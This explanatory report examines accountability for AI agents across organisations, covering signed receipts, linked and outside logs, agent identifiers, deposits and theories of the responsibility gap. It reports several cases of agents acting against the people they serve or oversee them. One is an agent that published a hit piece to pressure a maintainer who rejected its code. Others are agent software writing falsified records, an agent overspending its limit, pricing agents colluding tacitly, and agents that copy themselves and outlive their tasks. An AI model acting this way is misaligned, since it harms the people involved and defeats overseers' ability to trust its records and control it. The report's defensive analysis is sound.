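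A common token format would also need a common vocabulary. If B's token allows "server parts" and D's catalogue lists the item as "rack equipment", D's software can't determine whether the order is within the limit. Otsuka and colleagues give this as one reason services can't yet check automatically that authority narrows at each hop.

Without waiting for a standard, the buyer could agree on a token format and a list of product categories with its regular brokers and suppliers, and write into their contracts that an order without a valid token doesn't bind the buyer. That is manageable for ten suppliers, but it won't help with a supplier that C finds in a public directory.

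## Can separate organisations keep a record that fits together?

A token attached to C's order could show how much C was authorised to spend, but the buyer and the broker might still disagree about what B wrote. Suppose this time both companies log the exchange. In the buyer's log, B sends an instruction for purchase PO-5512 at 10:05. In the broker's log, C starts job 8831 at 9:58, because the broker's clock is seven minutes slow. The broker ran 40 jobs that morning, and neither log contains the other company's reference number. An investigator with both logs would struggle to show that PO-5512 and job 8831 are the same task.

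Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which both records exist but nobody can join them. Neither company can fix this by logging more, because they lack a common way to refer to the same event. Using the Agent2Agent protocol isn't enough either, since Xiong and colleagues expect production use to need richer audit trails than it guarantees.

### Why a company's own log persuades nobody else

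Oswal and Cadeddu point out that in ordinary logging, the party under scrutiny writes, stores and displays the evidence about itself. That is fine for finding bugs, but in a dispute the broker might reject the buyer's gateway log for this reason, even if the log is readable.

One vendor's product signs its records and lets customers check an exported copy with a separate tool, without using the vendor's systems. The vendor admits that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export could show that the record had changed. The vendor describes a checking program that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company can test for this kind of failure by occasionally altering a test record to see whether its checks detect the change.

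In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then made aider, the software for a coding agent, write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software sealed its records so that later edits would be detectable, but the seals passed inspection in all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were sealed. A separate ledger of the messages between the software and the model revealed all 28 falsifications.

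Reading the records carefully was a poor substitute for the ledger. Of 115 altered records, panels of human readers spotted 37%. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones spotted 49%.

Records can also be wrong by accident. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies, for example because they contained several tool calls at once. It saved neither the replies nor the rejections, but the records of those runs looked complete.

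### Building a joint record of the B–C exchange

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations keep separate log segments that fit together through shared identities, participants' signatures and a tamper-evident log. Later designs add receipts and outside timestamps. For the server parts, the companies could build the joint record in five steps.

The buyer gives the purchase a random number, T-71, as a **shared task identifier**, and each agent passes it on with the work. Both companies file the 10:05 message under T-71, hop 3, so an investigator can find the matching entries despite the slow clock. The number identifies only the task, so the companies also need verifiable identities for their agents. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues note, the joined record could point to an agent that belongs to none of the participants.

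The buyer's system, as the sender, signs the record of B's message, including the words "at most $10,000 in total". The signature commits the buyer to that text but doesn't prove that B sent it. B might have sent a message with no limit, and the buyer might have written and signed a version with the limit after seeing the invoice.

**The receiver signs a receipt.** The broker's system computes a hash of the message it received, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does, and signs the hash. If B left out the limit, the signed hash won't match a copy the buyer has edited to add it. If B included the limit, the broker can't plausibly deny having received it.

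Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, define a receipt as the receiver's signed statement that it accepted a specific message for processing under a named policy. The receipt doesn't show that anyone understood the message or carried it out. The broker could also read the instruction and withhold the receipt. A contract can discourage this, for instance by stating that an instruction without a receipt gives the broker no authority to buy.

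**Links between entries.** Each company includes the previous entry's hash when it computes the next one:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

H is the hash function. Changing entry 1 changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃. If someone outside the company has a copy of h₃, the company can't secretly alter any of the three entries. It could still delete later entries. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a design for agents from different organisations, reports a test in which hash links like these revealed edited entries but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

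Every minute, each company sends its latest hash and entry count to **an outside log** that neither of them runs. If a hash covering B's message reaches the log at 10:06, the buyer can't have written the message after the invoice arrived. A company can backdate its own records, but it can't backdate the outside log's record of when a hash arrived. The entry count also makes later deletions visible.

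| Part | What it establishes about the B–C exchange | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | Which entries the companies assigned to the same task | Whether the entries are accurate |
| Buyer's signature | The buyer stands by this text | Whether B sent it |
| Broker's receipt | The broker's system accepted this text | Whether the limit reached C's language model |
| Links between entries | Earlier entries still match a later hash | Whether the entries were true when written |
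| Outside log | The entry existed by 10:06 | Whether other messages went unrecorded |

With all five parts in place, investigators could distinguish between the three accounts of the missing exchange. If the receipt matches a message that includes the limit, C exceeded its instructions, but if that message has no limit, B made the mistake. If an impostor without the buyer's key wrote to C, the message would lack a valid signature and the broker's system should have rejected it.

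### Messages that nobody recorded

Signatures and hashes protect the entries in a log, but they can't protect an entry that isn't there. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example from a law firm. The log of the firm's document agent lists three emails to outsiders, and every entry has a valid signature, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Comparing the two records shows that the log is missing an email, but not which of these happened.

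Companies therefore need to compare their records in both directions. The buyer should have a receipt for every message it sent to the broker, and the broker should find an entry in the buyer's records for every receipt it signed. A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete.

Zhao also proves that confirming a claim takes different evidence from disproving it. One reliably recorded order above its limit disproves the claim that every order stayed within its limit. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs independent records that would have shown any order above its limit. If only the agent's own log exists, Zhao would have the auditor answer "undecidable" and name the missing record, which is unsatisfying for the buyer but better than treating the log as proof.

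None of this catches an omission that both sides agree on. Suppose a buyer's manager phones the broker at 10:12 and raises the limit to $14,000, and they agree to keep the call out of their records. Their logs will match. The supplier's record of a $14,000 order might expose the arrangement, because no recorded authority covers an order that large. But if the broker had sent the supplier a forged authorisation, or the supplier was in on the arrangement, all the records might fit together and still be false.

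### A precedent from the web

A similar system already works for websites. Browsers recognise a site by its certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Somebody used it to intercept Iranian users' traffic before Google found out.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published as a technical specification in 2013, makes unauthorised website certificates much harder to hide. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, and site owners check the logs for certificates they never requested. In September 2015, Google found one for google.com that a Symantec subsidiary had issued without permission.

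These logs can prove what they contain with little data. A log hashes its records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that one record is among a million, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, that is about 640 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. In newer systems, outside witnesses also sign the final hash, which makes it harder for the log's operator to show different histories to different people.

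Certificate Transparency owes much of its success to browser enforcement. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an authority that refuses to take part can't sell certificates that work in those browsers. No single gatekeeper has that power over agents, though a marketplace could come close by refusing to settle payments for orders without receipts. Public logging also suits certificates because they are public documents, whereas the broker won't want its prices in a public log.

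### What prototypes for agents cost

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) adapts the idea to agents in a protocol called Sello. When an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in an open log. In the purchase, the broker's service would publish a receipt that only the buyer could open. Sello also limits the damage from a stolen signing key by relying on the time at which the log recorded each receipt. Receipts logged before the key was revoked stay valid, but any logged later are invalid, even if a forger backdates them.

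Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so the owner can't tell an idle agent from one acting elsewhere. The log's operator could also return only ten of 20 matching receipts, each with a valid proof. The owner could guard against such omissions by publishing to several logs, or by downloading a whole log and searching it.

Alshammari and Bahsi built a different prototype, which packages the evidence for each message so an auditor can check it years later without access to either company's systems. They tested it on 300 synthetic medical cases, each with a referral, a scan order, a result and an insurance claim. The prototype rejected all 17 kinds of faulty evidence in their first set.

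In a later test, the researchers replaced the result that a claim relied on with another valid result for the same case and examination, and the program accepted the substitute every time. They fixed this by making the claim's signature cover the exact result, and the new version rejected all 200 wrong references. An order for server parts could have the same problem if its file contained a genuine $14,000 approval for last month's order.

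| Prototype | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | About 0.17 ms |
| Figuera's Sello | Creating one receipt | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes |
| Alshammari and Bahsi's verifier | Checking one insurance claim | 0.93 s, with 6.9 KB of stored evidence |
| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Keeping a second record of an agent's run | 1.08 times the size of the agent's own record at best, 2.78 times as stored |

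These requirements are small. A million exchanges at 6.9 kilobytes each would take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Rereading the log's history took up most of the time needed to check a claim, and without that step the time fell to 0.35 seconds.

The figures come from the prototypes' own developers, and they leave out some of the harder conditions. Figuera used a simulated log, so the 0.45 milliseconds doesn't include sending a receipt over a network. In Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, the same administrators controlled the log and its witness, although the two should be independent in real use. Their cost figures also exclude the acceptance receipts, which they tested separately. According to Figuera, no services were using Sello in 2026.

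The ledger that Dai and colleagues built has the best evidence of accuracy. They fixed its rules in advance, then ran three agent programs on a model from a vendor they hadn't used before. Comparing the ledger with the agents' records exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The comparison also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but those all came from SWE-agent and were missing tool calls. This strongly supports having a second party write a record, though all the tasks were short coding jobs under one operator.

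### What the contract has to settle

The buyer and the broker still have to agree on who keeps the records and who may see them. They could start by agreeing on how long to keep them. In the Medicare case, the warning came after 83 days, so an agency that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have had none of its own left to check. Commercial disputes can start much later, since a company in most American states has four years to sue over a sale of goods. The statutory periods for keeping AI logs are shorter and cover few agents, so the contract should set its own retention period.

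The companies also need to keep old public keys, along with each key's owner and validity dates. Otherwise, an auditor in 2029 may not be able to tell whose signature is on a record from 2026. Alshammari and Bahsi leave this to the organisations.

An investigator also needs access to the records. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. The parties should also agree beforehand which records would settle a claim. A clause for this purchase might entitle an auditor to every entry under T-71 within five working days of a complaint, and forbid both companies from deleting those entries in the meantime.

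Reid and colleagues recommend a joint response plan for data leaks, agreed in advance. Such a plan could also cover other incidents and name a contact at each company who can stop its agents and preserve its records. With a named contact, Services Australia might have read OpenAI's warning sooner.

They also want participants in a shared environment to report incidents to one another. A failure that starts in one company's agent may cause damage only at another company, so the first may never hear about it. If the broker's agent misreads "at most" for one customer, the broker's other customers would want to know that week.

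### Patterns that no participant can see

Some failures don't show up in any single delegation chain. In an example from Reid and colleagues, the agents of several sellers on a marketplace each learn that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. The agents never contact each other, but prices settle well above the competitive level. Each seller's record of its own agent is complete and shows reasonable decisions.

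The marketplace can see all the prices. Reid and colleagues suggest that it monitor them for matching rises and automatically suspend the agents involved. More generally, they propose that shared infrastructure combine data from all participants to detect failures that no participant could find alone.

Suspension on this evidence alone seems too hasty, because sellers' prices also rise together when their costs rise. A matching rise is a good reason to look at the agents' recorded reasoning before deciding. The companies should also send their data to an independent operator instead of to each other, since competitors that exchange current prices may break competition law.

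Monitoring could help the buyer as well. Suppose the broker's agent exceeds its limit on 2% of orders. A buyer that places 50 orders a year would see about one case and probably treat it as a fluke. An independent operator that collects reports from 100 such buyers would see about 100 cases.

### Secrets, personal data and small firms

The broker has good reasons to object to shared records, because its messages contain suppliers' prices and perhaps the methods it sells. Selective disclosure lets it prove one entry without revealing the rest. The broker publishes only hashes of its messages. If a dispute arises, it gives the auditor the message for T-71, and the auditor checks that message against the published hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of every event and can disclose them one event at a time.

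A hash alone hides a short entry poorly, because a competitor could hash "limit: $9,000", "limit: $10,000" and so on until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The public part of a receipt can also reveal information. Sello's receipts show which service signed them, so rivals could count how many the broker issues, even though they can't read the rest.

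A company may have to delete personal data from a record that is supposed to be permanent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that hashes a digest of each message and stores the encrypted message separately. The operator can make a message unrecoverable without invalidating the links between entries. The log still proves that a decision took place and its outcome, but an investigator can no longer read the message. A company should therefore pause deletion once a dispute begins, if the law allows it.

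An independent custodian could hold evidence that neither company trusts the other to keep. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an auditor must still trust the operator if the log sits in the operator's own systems, and proposes keeping sensitive files private while recording only their hashes elsewhere. A custodian that holds only hashes can't leak the messages, but it can't replace a lost one either. If it holds encrypted copies, the companies could give one key each to the buyer, the broker and an arbitrator, and let any two of the keys open them. Figuera suggests letting a regulator decrypt receipts too, but hasn't built this.

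For a small broker, the main burden is probably the work of connecting its agent. Oswal and Cadeddu report that in their system, a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one. Most of that code is reusable, which helps a company with ten agents but not a broker with one. The broker has more work if each large customer demands its own format, and Reid and colleagues warn that no institution yet has the job of making different vendors' identity systems work together. A marketplace could provide one format and issue the receipts itself. The companies could also require receipts only for orders above, say, $1,000.

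A small firm may already have an independent record of its language model calls, held by the company that supplies the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their own ledger. In the purchase, such a copy could show whether the $10,000 limit ever reached C's language model, which the broker's receipt can't show. But the copies belong to the broker's account, and the provider may not keep them for long. The buyer would benefit from having access written into the contract while the broker still wants its business.

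## What can be done about agents with no identifiable operator?

The buyer can ask the broker to keep records because it knows who the broker is. In February 2026, a volunteer programmer had to deal with an agent whose operator he couldn't identify, and a security company found that a popular social network for agents knew very little about who ran them.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

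Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to it on the code-sharing site GitHub. As Willison (2026) recounts, the proposal was clearly AI-generated and Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

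Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This suggested that software was doing the work, but gave no clue about who had set it up. Shambaugh asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove they controlled the agent, the operator would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

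The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this to mid-February. The operator published an explanation on the agent's blog, which at least showed that they had access to it. They called the agent a social experiment and said they had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. They had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

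Shambaugh couldn't verify most of this, because he had no logs beyond the agent's public actions and the operator had an incentive to play down their role. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. Even the operator couldn't say when some of the more combative lines were added to the agent's configuration file, which the agent could edit.

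The operator chose which questions to answer, and nobody could make them answer the rest. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and it became inactive on GitHub. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

### The owners behind Moltbook's agents

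According to its operator, MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, is the source of the widely repeated figure of 17,000 people behind them. Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database, where it found about 17,000 owners with an average of 88 agents each.

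Wiz counted records and didn't trace each agent to a person. Owners used a token to claim their agents, so an agent that nobody claimed may have had no owner record.

An owner record doesn't establish who the owner is, either. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the X accounts that 18,651 owners had linked to their agents. Of these accounts, 30.9% had no followers, which may mean that people created them just for Moltbook. The study also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents had names that looked like part of a batch, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 71.1% of the accounts behind agents had a default picture and no biography.

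The true number of people could therefore be well below 17,000. The number of working agents was probably also far below 1.5 million. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 in 61 days of collecting data, although limits on data access may have hidden some.

Wiz also found that Moltbook couldn't tell an agent from a person running a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people later got around the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. Even perfect verification of this kind would only show that an account belonged to an agent, not who ran the agent.

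The exposed database also contained the agents' login tokens, so an intruder could have posted as any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that such mistakes make identities ambiguous. An owner who was honest about which agents were theirs could still have been blamed for a stranger's post.

Reid and colleagues cite Wiz's figures as some evidence of identity fabrication. The figures are better evidence that identities were free to create, because anyone could register thousands of agents without lying about who they were.

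### Why contracts don't work here

Shambaugh couldn't have required the operator to keep records or name a contact, because he had no contract with them and didn't know who they were. His case falls in the open tier that Reid and colleagues describe, where no authority can issue identities to every agent or make agents use them, partly because the agents are spread across many countries.

Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have little reason to identify anyone else's. An independently hosted agent, such as MJ Rathbun, has no obvious party to issue it an ID. If it behaves badly, it can come back under another name.

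Companies that an agent depends on may know more about its operator than its victim does. GitHub presumably had the sign-up details of MJ Rathbun's operator, and the model providers may have had payment records. A court might order the companies to hand over this information, but Shambaugh would have had to bring a case and work out which providers to ask. A platform can also close an agent's account without knowing who runs the agent, which keeps it off that platform until its operator opens another.

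### Tying an agent to someone responsible

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that others can use to look up information about it, which might include whom to contact if it malfunctions. In MJ Rathbun's case, a link to the operator would have been more useful than a description of the agent, because its model and instructions both kept changing.

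An operator can create a **decentralised identifier** without asking a central authority. The operator holds a matching secret key and proves control of the identifier by signing with it. A signature alone shows only that the same key holder has returned. A **verifiable credential** adds a statement signed by somebody else, such as "this identifier belongs to a registered company called Acme". The recipient can check the issuer's signature, but still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

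The standards for both are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but agents have no widely trusted issuer. Their closest model is Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates to websites. That comparison seems optimistic, because Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. To find out who is responsible for an agent, an issuer would have to examine identity documents or company records. That would cost more, and a fraudster might submit stolen documents.

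Web Bot Auth is a method in which an agent's software signs each web request, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the operator publishes at its own web address. This makes it hard for a stranger's agent to impersonate a well-known company's. But for an unfamiliar operator, it reveals only a web address, which anyone can buy. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies identify their agents this way even when nobody requires it.

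Registries collect identifiers so that people and agents can look them up. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) treats registration and discovery as one of four pillars of a secure open network. A registry helps with accountability only if someone checks its entries. Moltbook's database was in effect a registry with 1.5 million entries and hardly any checks.

### One operator with many identities

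One party can also pose as many parties, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This is particularly damaging to reputation scores. Suppose a broker's agent cheats three customers, who each leave a bad review. The broker then creates 97 more agents, which each leave a good review, so 97% of the reviews are now positive. If the marketplace knew that all 97 agents belonged to the broker, it could discard their reviews and the score would fall to zero.

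The broker could also drop the agent with the bad reviews and start again under a new name. A marketplace can discourage this by giving newcomers little trust, but then honest newcomers suffer too.

Reid and colleagues describe another weakness of reputation scores, which is that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they combine reports about an agent. Platforms would therefore need to reward people for reporting bad experiences. The researchers know of no working reputation system that solves both problems. Project NANDA at MIT is assembling a registry that many institutions would run, with scores for accuracy, punctuality and incidents. But if agents supply the reports about each other, they can collude to distort those scores.

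Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. Someone could still run 88 agents, but others could see that all 88 had the same owner. Reid and colleagues compare this to the checks on identity documents, phone numbers and credit cards that websites use against duplicate accounts, and concede that such checks are hard to scale. An operator could also pay other people to lend their credentials.

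Statistical detection needs no credentials. It can find patterns like the batch names on Moltbook, though a careful operator would choose more varied names.

Requiring a deposit for each identity makes it expensive to create many of them. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin to submit code. A deposit differs from a charge in that the agent's operator would get the money back if nothing went wrong. A $10 deposit for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have totaled $15 million, so most of those agents would probably never have been created. Someone with a single agent would have needed only $10.

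A deposit deters fraud only if the expected loss is larger than the gain. If an agent deposits $100 and has a 50% chance of losing it for cheating, the expected loss is $50, so an operator could still profit from a $4,000 fraud. The platform also has to hold the deposit for a while after the agent leaves. Otherwise, an operator could reuse the same $100 for 88 identities, one after another. Someone would also have to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and $100 would do little to repair a damaged reputation.

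### Refusing requests from unidentified agents

Even without these measures, an organisation can protect itself by limiting what it does for agents it can't identify. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which outside agents a company's own agents may deal with, what checks they need at different levels of risk, and when they should withdraw. A supplier might let any agent read its catalogue but give credit only to companies it has verified. It could also accept orders from unidentified agents that pay in advance, since it wouldn't need to find the buyer later to collect payment.

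Any such limits should apply to the combined total for all unidentified agents. If the supplier gave each one $500 of credit, an operator with 88 agents could take $44,000 of goods without paying.

Refusal wouldn't have helped Shambaugh. He had already turned down the agent's code, and the agent didn't need his permission to write about him. GitHub was better placed to impose conditions, because the agent used it to submit code, post comments and publish its blog.

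The proposals differ in who has to do the work and how well they cope with multiple identities:

| Proposal | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it reveals | If one operator has many identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier linked to a responsible party | A platform or other trusted body | Anyone dealing with the agent | Whom to contact | Others can spot them if the issuer checks who is behind each one |
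| Decentralised identifier | The operator | The counterparty | That the same key holder is back | More are free |
| Verifiable credential | A third party | The counterparty | Whatever the third party vouches for | The issuer can allow one root credential per person |
| Signed web request | The operator | The website | A web address | Each needs its own address to look unrelated |
| Registry entry | Whoever runs the registry | Anyone who looks it up | Whatever the registry has verified | Unlimited if registration is open |
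| Reputation score | A platform, from others' reports | The counterparty | Past conduct, as reported | They can praise each other |
| Deposit | The operator pays, and a platform holds the money | The platform | That some money is available | Each one costs more |
| Refusal | Nobody | The organisation receiving the request | Nothing | Little effect if limits cover all unidentified agents |

### Getting operators to take part

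An operator who wants to avoid responsibility won't volunteer for a registry. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* presents a memo from a workshop that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The foundation announced it in September 2026. The memo recommends action in five areas:

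- **Identify:** standard agent IDs, registries of models, and other infrastructure for attribution.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- **Report:** ways to find and report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

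The incentives should work best on companies. A government that bought only agents with standard IDs would give vendors a strong reason to adopt them, and an insurer could charge more for agents without one. Neither would matter much to a hobbyist running a free agent on a rented machine.

A platform's entry rules would affect that hobbyist directly. Shambaugh wants policy that covers identifying agents, tracing their ownership and making their operators liable, and that requires platforms to enforce it. He notes that the large AI companies' safety filters can't stop people from running open models on their own computers. If GitHub required a verified operator for every automated account, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have had to register, lie or go elsewhere. They might have lied, since GitHub would also have trouble spotting an agent that claimed to be a person.

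### The case for anonymity

People can have good reasons to run an agent anonymously. An employee might use one to publish evidence of a company's wrongdoing, and an agent that criticises a government could put its operator in danger. Shambaugh had more reason than most to want the operator named, but he still thought publishing clues to that person's identity would do more harm than good. A database of operators could also leak. Moltbook's database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, and a registry holding passports and home addresses would be a much more attractive target.

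One answer is to keep the operator's identity sealed until the agent causes harm. An independent identity provider would check the operator's documents and give the agent a credential that shows only a reference number. GitHub and Shambaugh would see the number but not the name. If someone complained, the provider could forward the message to the operator without revealing the name. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator on the first day and asked them to switch the agent off. If the operator ignored him or the harm was serious, a court or other independent body could order the provider to reveal the name.

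That body would have to be careful, because a company could invent a complaint to unmask a critic. The operator should have a chance to object before anyone opens the record. The provider would also need to be trustworthy, and it might be in a country whose courts ignore foreign requests.

A credential can also link an operator's agents on one platform without revealing the operator's name. It could give the operator one pseudonym per platform, different on each. Moltbook could then tell that 88 agents had the same owner, but GitHub couldn't match that owner to any of its own accounts. This would deal with fake reviews while revealing very little about the operator.

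### Small developers and large platforms

Independent developers could lose access even if they are acting legitimately. They may be unable to afford a deposit for every agent, or may live in a place whose identity documents the credential issuer doesn't accept. If websites recognised only credentials from a few large AI companies, self-hosted agents would be shut out even if they behaved well.

Requiring identity only for high-stakes actions would reduce this problem. An agent could read public pages and propose code under a lasting pseudonym, and would need a verified operator only to move money or change widely used software. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions count as high-stakes. Most lists of them would probably leave out publishing a blog post, which is how MJ Rathbun did its damage.

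Sealing an operator's identity works better for publishing, because the decision to unseal it can depend on what the agent wrote. For large payments, it makes more sense to identify the operator before the payment, since the money may be gone by the time anyone opens the record.

Large platforms could gain a lot of power from an identity requirement. A marketplace that issued the IDs could charge for them, learn who trades with whom, or withdraw a competitor's. Regulators could require platforms to accept IDs from any issuer that meets a public standard, and give operators a right of appeal when an issuer withdraws one. But if a platform has to accept 20 issuers, dishonest operators will look for the most careless. Web browsers had a similar weakness, since they trusted certificates from DigiNotar as well as those from more secure certificate authorities.

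All of these schemes assume that somebody is running the agent. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and keep running after their task ends. At best, an identifier would lead to whoever launched the first copy, who might no longer be able to stop the rest. Reid and colleagues suggest capping an agent's spending, resources and number of copies, but the operator would have to set these limits while still in control.

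## Who should bear responsibility when the record stays incomplete?

Suppose the buyer and the broker know who they are dealing with, and an auditor has searched both companies' systems, but nobody can find what B wrote to C. The supplier has a valid contract for $14,000. The buyer meant to spend at most $10,000, so somebody has to bear the other $4,000. If the matter is left undecided, the buyer bears the whole loss, because it must pay the supplier and can't prove a claim against the broker.

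A fair rule for such cases depends on why responsibility is missing. Three possible explanations, all older than today's AI agents, are that too many people contributed, that nobody had enough control, and that the blame landed on the wrong person.

### Too many contributors

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which Bovens sees in large organisations. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) examines the problem in government and argues that the usual answers, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility.

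Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996, counting it among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four. The other three are that developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. The broker could use all three as excuses by calling C's overspend a glitch, saying that C made the decision, and pointing to a clause in its terms of service. Many hands is harder to deal with because it can arise even when everyone is honest.

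Thompson's later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because then either all its members are equally to blame or all of them are excused. He would first look for individuals whose acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and who didn't act under compulsion or in ignorance. Investigators find more of these people if they describe the failure narrowly. For example, it may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, since a competent manager should expect common kinds of mistake without having to foresee each one.

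This helps with the purchase, where it may be impossible to say who caused the overspend. There is probably an answer to who let B deal with brokers on an unlogged channel, and an investigator can find it without the missing messages.

Thompson accepts that the harm can still exceed anything the individuals involved could reasonably answer for. He proposes naming overseers in advance and requiring them to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame for the neglect, even if many people caused the next failure. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding individual responsibility in its 567-page report. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination", which gave later reformers little idea of whose job to change.

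Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think people conclude too quickly that nobody in a group can be responsible. But an overseer works best inside one organisation. The buyer can put someone in charge of B's channels, but that person has no authority over the broker. Unless both companies trade on a marketplace that appoints an overseer, nobody is responsible for the connection between them.

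### Nobody in control

There is a right individual to blame only if somebody had enough control to deserve it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be no such person.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody using a candle expects that.

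A learning machine doesn't fit either case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses a meeting. The operator didn't tell the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Some errors are also unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that blaming either party would be unjust, and that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

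Most current agents use language models that don't retrain themselves during a task, so the analogy isn't exact. But an agent's behaviour still depends on what it reads and which other agents it meets, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could. Matthias also anticipated that a creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene, because an autonomous agent acts beyond what he calls its creator's "observation horizon".

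### Blame for the nearest person

People usually assign blame soon, even when the record is incomplete. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed how much water was left. Operators inferred from other readings that there was too much and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

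Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that every accident follows this pattern. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, but they reported the accidents only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. This suggests that early publicity is one reason operators get blamed. Elish studies how people perceive blame, but she expects those perceptions to influence official inquiries.

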